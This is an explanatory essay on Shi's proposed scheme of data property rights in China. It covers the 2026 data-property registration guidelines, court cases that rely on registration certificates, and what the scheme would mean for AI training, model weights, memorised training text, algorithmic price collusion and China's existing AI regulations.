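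So under Shen's scheme, the passenger could license her trip history to a researcher or an insurer. She generally couldn't give it to a rival ride-hailing company, because Shen also imposes a duty not to pass jointly created data to the processor's direct competitors without a good reason or an agreement. This restriction removes much of the benefit for competition, so Shi would presumably dislike it.

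Shi's position on individuals is closer to Wang's. He complains that the official definitions favour processors, but his own scheme gives them the rights to hold, use and operate the data. Content subjects are protected by limits on those rights and can authorise other companies. Shi doesn't require a company to hand over a copy of the data, and he gives the passenger no share of the revenue, even though he criticises current law for giving individuals hardly any.

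Unlike Shi, Shen also has a rule for data with several holders, adapted from Article 861 of the Civil Code on jointly developed trade secrets. Each holder may use the data internally, but a transfer or an exclusive licence needs every holder's consent. This works well for three companies that pool their records. But if every passenger counts as a holder, an exclusive licence over the raw trip data could need the consent of millions of people, which is the "anticommons" that Zhou fears.

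### Registration after Shi's article

In 2025 Shi complained that data registration was a formality and carried little weight. He overgeneralized about the registrars' checks even then, because rules in Shandong and Shenzhen, which Zhang Suhua lists, provided for a substantive review.

Since then the National Data Administration has issued trial guidelines for a national system to register data property rights, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026). It released a draft for comment on 3 April. Legal Daily's *国家数据产权登记服务系统上线试运行* (2026) gives the guidelines' date as 1 July 2026, and MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) reports that the agency published them on 4 July.

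The rules now require the review to be more than a formality. Registrars must check that the applicant has described the data accurately, obtained it lawfully and shown a clear right to it. They may question third parties, and they publish most applications for five working days so that others can object. They face penalties for errors they make deliberately or through gross negligence. But apart from time spent on objections and extra documents, they normally have only ten working days, which is a short time to establish whether a company lawfully collected data on ten million trips.

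The legal effect of registration has changed less. Under the guidelines, a certificate can support a sale, a loan or an entry in the company's accounts, and serve as evidence in a dispute. Anyone who disagrees with the registrar's decision can still go to arbitration or court. An administrative guideline can't create a new property right, and Zhang Suhua notes that the national legislature's 2023 plan listed data ownership among the projects not yet ready for legislation. National Law Review's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) found no new enforcement right in the April draft.

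The guidelines do fill one of the gaps Shi identified, by setting out who may register which right. The answer depends mainly on how the applicant got the data:

- A company that lawfully collects data in its own business may register all three rights.
- So may a person or firm that contracts with someone else to collect data it helps to generate, once it has obtained the data. This is close to Shen's position.
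- A company that lawfully scrapes public web pages may register holding and use, and may also register the right to operate a product made from them if it doesn't substantially replace the original service.
- Companies that merge their data without a clear contract may each register holding and use, but need the others' consent to register the right to operate.
- A contractor that processes data for a client normally gets nothing.

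Government bodies cannot register the data they collect in their official duties, but a bus company can usually register the data it collects. Several parties may register the same right in the same data without excluding each other. This fits Shi's general preference for weak exclusivity but is hard to reconcile with the exclusive holding he allows for tables and forecasts.

People's Daily Online reported that the national system opened for trial operation on 11 September 2026, with the data exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen as registrars. The system is too new to have produced much evidence. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier pilot under the same agency had issued 83 certificates in Xiamen by February 2026 and Hangzhou's data exchange had issued more than 300 by April. The separate intellectual property registry for processed data is much larger, with over 48,000 certificates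 by the end of 2025.

Many companies evidently want certificates, but few use them to trade data. In a 2025 survey of 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang, only 171 had used their registered data commercially, and three quarters of those had used it in their own products or services. About 26 had licensed it to others and 13 had transferred it. If unclear rights were the main obstacle to trade, as Shi argues, one would expect companies with certificates to trade more than this, although the certificates don't create a full property right.

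The certificates have been more useful in court than Shi's complaint suggests. When a company copied 200 hours of recordings from DataTang's registered speech collection, the Beijing courts accepted the certificate as initial evidence that DataTang had obtained the data lawfully and had a legitimate interest in it. DataTang had released those hours free for non-commercial use, so the appeal court held that they were not a trade secret. It still found unfair competition, partly because the defendant had broken the non-commercial condition, and upheld damages of 100,000 yuan. Shi wants similar limits on the purposes for which open data can be used. In a larger case, a Nanjing court treated a certificate as important evidence and awarded the full 30 million yuan claimed over data taken from an Alibaba analytics service. Both courts relied on laws that don't require a new data right, so the certificates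 helped prove the claims but were not their legal basis.

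## What data rights mean for algorithms and AI

Shi has said little about AI directly. On 24 December 2025 he published an opinion piece in Legal Daily, the Party's newspaper for legal affairs, calling for legislation to promote the healthy development of AI, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). His 2025 article on data rights doesn't discuss how developers train models, and it mentions algorithms mainly as something companies spend money on. Readers therefore have to infer what his scheme would mean for AI from the rules he wrote for data in general.

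His opinion piece appeared during a debate over whether China needs an AI law. In June 2025, representatives in the National People's Congress, the national legislature, proposed a law that would support innovation, classify risks and set up ethical assessments, the law firm HSF Kramer reports. In *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law*, Mei (2025) argues that it is too early for a single statute, partly because the law responds to technology late and only to a limited extent. Mei would eventually base such a statute on deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines, which is a different starting point from Shi's. Shi cites earlier work by Mei among the objections to data rights. China has since committed to more research on an AI law and then to drafting one, according to *中国人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI legislation"), an essay in a Hong Kong journal.

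### How poor data reaches developers

AI developers have to clean poor data, which Shi blames on unclear data rights. They also have to manage legal risk and build a separate interface for each supplier's system. In his 2025 article, he argues that this work uses money that could have gone to improving algorithms and models. The largest firms block access to their data, so smaller companies can't challenge them, and Shi expects the market to stagnate, with everyone building much the same applications.

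He gives no figures for these costs, and clearer rights would reduce only some of them. A start-up that wants to train software to find tumours on chest scans would spend less time checking whether each hospital could lawfully supply its images. It would still have to deal with blurred scans, missing diagnoses and incompatible file formats, and meet its duties to the patients under the Personal Information Protection Law.

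Lin (2025), in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation*, describes similar problems, with China's training data too scarce, too poor in quality and too scattered. But Lin blames the commercial environment, regulation and the weak use of public data, and proposes open datasets from research institutes, a national platform for public data and an exemption from intellectual property rules. Regulators would be lenient about the data that goes into a model and strict about its output. Shi wants to define more clearly whose permission a developer needs, whereas Lin's exemption would remove the need for some permissions.

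The use of data for AI has grown quickly in China even though data rights remain unsettled. Huang and colleagues, citing a national survey, report that AI training and inference (running a model after training) used 199.48 exabytes of data in 2025, up 42.9% in a year. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. The total data generated in the economy grew more slowly, by 27.3%, to 52.26 zettabytes, or about 52,000 exabytes. The number of high-quality datasets rose 61.1% to more than 110,000, and their combined size more than doubled to over 908 petabytes, a little under one exabyte. These figures don't separate data that developers bought from data they scraped or already had, so we can't use them to estimate how much faster AI might have grown with clearer rights. But companies and institutions were able to produce many more datasets without a statute on data rights.

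### Data walls and colluding algorithms

Shi's scheme wouldn't remove the data walls by itself, because it doesn't require a platform to give competitors its tables or derived data. Wang Wenjun (2024) warns in *数据产权分置下反垄断规则调适与制度构建* ("Adapting antitrust rules to divided data property") that giving rights to those who control data may strengthen the largest platforms' monopoly over it.

Wang Wenjun would make these platforms open up essential data. The authorities would assess a refusal by asking whether it shuts out direct rivals or firms at other levels of the supply chain, or blocks innovation. A platform could defend itself by showing that disclosure would harm privacy or weaken the incentive to invest. The proposal would fit well with Shi's scheme, since he accepts that the public interest can limit a company's rights in data. But it might come too late for a small AI developer if the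 authorities act only after a refusal has done its damage. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* ("Governing competition in general-purpose large models"), Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025) find low-level competition and structural monopoly side by side in the market for general-purpose AI models, and recommend some preventive regulation.

Shi's earlier work on algorithms deals with tacit collusion. For example, two petrol stations might each use software that checks the other's price every minute. If both programs learn that the rival immediately matches any price cut, neither will cut, and drivers will pay more even though the owners have never spoken. This is hard to prosecute as a cartel because the authorities normally need evidence of an agreement or some other coordinated conduct.

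CUPL gives the English title of Shi's 2020 paper as *Expanding the Application of the Collective Dominance Institution to the Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, and the paper argues for that expansion. Collective dominance means that several firms together have the kind of market power a single dominant firm has. China's Anti-Monopoly Law presumes it when two firms together hold at least two thirds of a market, or three hold at least three quarters, but exempts any firm with less than a tenth. If the petrol stations are collectively dominant, the authorities can pursue them for abusing that position without proving an agreement. They still have to prove the abuse, for instance by showing that the price was unfairly high, which is difficult when there is no competitive price to compare it with. The presumption also wouldn't cover twenty small hotels using the same pricing program.

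*Improvement of Theory for Identifying Monopolistic Concerted Practices in Algorithmic Era* proposes extending the existing rules on coordinated conduct. If a firm knew or could foresee its rivals' relevant information, the authorities would presume that the firms had exchanged information unless the firm proved otherwise. They would also look for human choices that made the market more transparent or the programs more alike. The proposal could cover the hotels, but where sellers post their prices publicly, nearly all of them can foresee what their rivals will charge, so the presumption might also apply to firms that are only responding to the market.

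Whichever route the authorities take, there is some tension with Shi's work on data, because he wants data to circulate widely and rival firms' software needs up-to-date figures on prices and sales to coordinate. His scheme leaves room for a limit, since companies may trade masked derived data freely only if they don't break mandatory rules, which presumably include the Anti-Monopoly Law. A company could then have a valid right to sell a set of price data but still be forbidden to sell it to its competitors.

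### Training a model under Shi's scheme

Training a model on a ride-hailing company's trip records for the company's own planning is fairly clearly a "use" of data, which the official definition generally confines to internal purposes. But Shi would not let companies use raw or structured data beyond their authorisation or the original purpose of collection. Forecasting demand for rides is arguably close to that purpose, but training a general chatbot on passengers' messages to drivers is not, so the company would need new authorisation. It could instead try to turn the messages into masked derived data, which Shi would let it use freely, but deleting names might not change the messages enough for them to qualify.

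The company might then sell access to the chatbot. Customers would receive its answers, not the messages themselves, so training still looks like internal use. That is harder to argue if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output, because anyone could then examine the model for traces of the data. If the weights count as derived data, publishing them would also fall under the right to operate.

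The official definition gives some support for treating model weights as derived data. It mentions modelling as one way to create derived data, and a file of weights has a very different form from the records behind it and may be worth far more. But a model works more like software than like a record. Customers want it for what it can do with a new question, and a developer can already protect secret weights under trade secret law. Treating weights as derived data would give the developer one of the strongest rights in Shi's scheme, with power to exclude others. Large firms would probably benefit most because they can afford the most training, which fits poorly with the scheme's aim of helping smaller companies get data.

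Shi also forbids the holder of derived data from tracing it back to the raw data. This rule is easy to apply to hourly trip counts, but language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including people's names and telephone numbers. If the rule covers only what the holder does, a developer can obey it by never looking for such passages, even if a stranger can extract them with the right prompt. If the rule instead requires the developer to guarantee that nobody can recover any training text, few large models would be legal.

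A more workable rule would require developers to take reasonable precautions, such as removing duplicate passages before training (models memorise repeated text more easily) and testing the finished model for leaks. Shi would have to allow an exception for this testing, because it involves trying to recover raw data. Developers also wouldn't be exempt from the Personal Information Protection Law just because the data is labelled "derived". The law still covers a telephone number that the chatbot can repeat, because the number isn't anonymised.

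Authors have no obvious place in Shi's scheme. His content subject is the person or company that the data is about, and a novel usually isn't about the novelist. Copyright law still protects the book, but somebody has to decide whether developers may train AI on it. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang), a draft law by a group of scholars, would allow training on copyrighted works in most cases. Zhang Linghan, a member of the group, is a professor at Shi's university.

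Li Mingxuan (2025), in *On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models*, makes a similar argument about data property. Developers get most of their training data from public web pages and open datasets. As the law protects data more strongly, developers need permission from more data holders, far too many to bargain with, and the holders can't easily trace who has used their data. Li concludes that the market for licences fails and that the law should let developers train without permission, which usually wouldn't harm the holders' market.

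This is a serious difficulty for Shi, who expects clearer rights to lower the cost of dealing in data. He may be right about a few hospitals selling scans to a start-up, because the parties can identify each other and negotiate. But a developer using text from millions of web pages would mainly learn from clear rights how many permissions it lacked. Li's claim about harm, however, doesn't hold for every supplier. DataTang, the company in the Beijing speech data case, had registered 1,505 hours of recordings and released only about 200 hours under an open licence. If a company sells recordings for AI training, a developer who trains on them without paying deprives the company of a sale.

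### The rules already in force

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that China has no single AI statute. Developers instead work under general laws on data and cybersecurity. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* also lists narrower rules, including those on recommendation algorithms (2022), deep synthesis (artificially generated or altered media, 2023), and generative AI.

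The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, deal most directly with training data. They apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data, providers must write clear instructions, train the labellers and check samples of their work.

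The measures don't settle what makes a source lawful when a company buys data from someone else. Shi's scheme would help, because a buyer could point to the seller's right to operate the data. The measures also make the developer responsible for improving the quality of its training data, while Shi hopes secure rights will persuade suppliers to improve their data before they sell it.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, now has an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, developing training data and computing power, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks. It does not specify who holds rights in the training data.

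The recommendation rules apply regardless of how a company obtained its data. Providers must tell users that an algorithm is selecting what they see and let them turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Providers may not use consumers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Platforms that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay and rest. So a ride-hailing company with an undisputed right to its trip records could still break the rules by charging regular passengers more or by pushing drivers to work without a break.

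Data rights have even less to do with how a chatbot interacts with its users, who can come to depend on it even if its developer paid for all of its training text. In December 2025 the cyberspace regulator proposed rules for AI systems that act like humans, as Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) reports. The draft would require providers to remind users that they are dealing with AI when they log in and every two hours after that, or when they show signs of depending on it too much.
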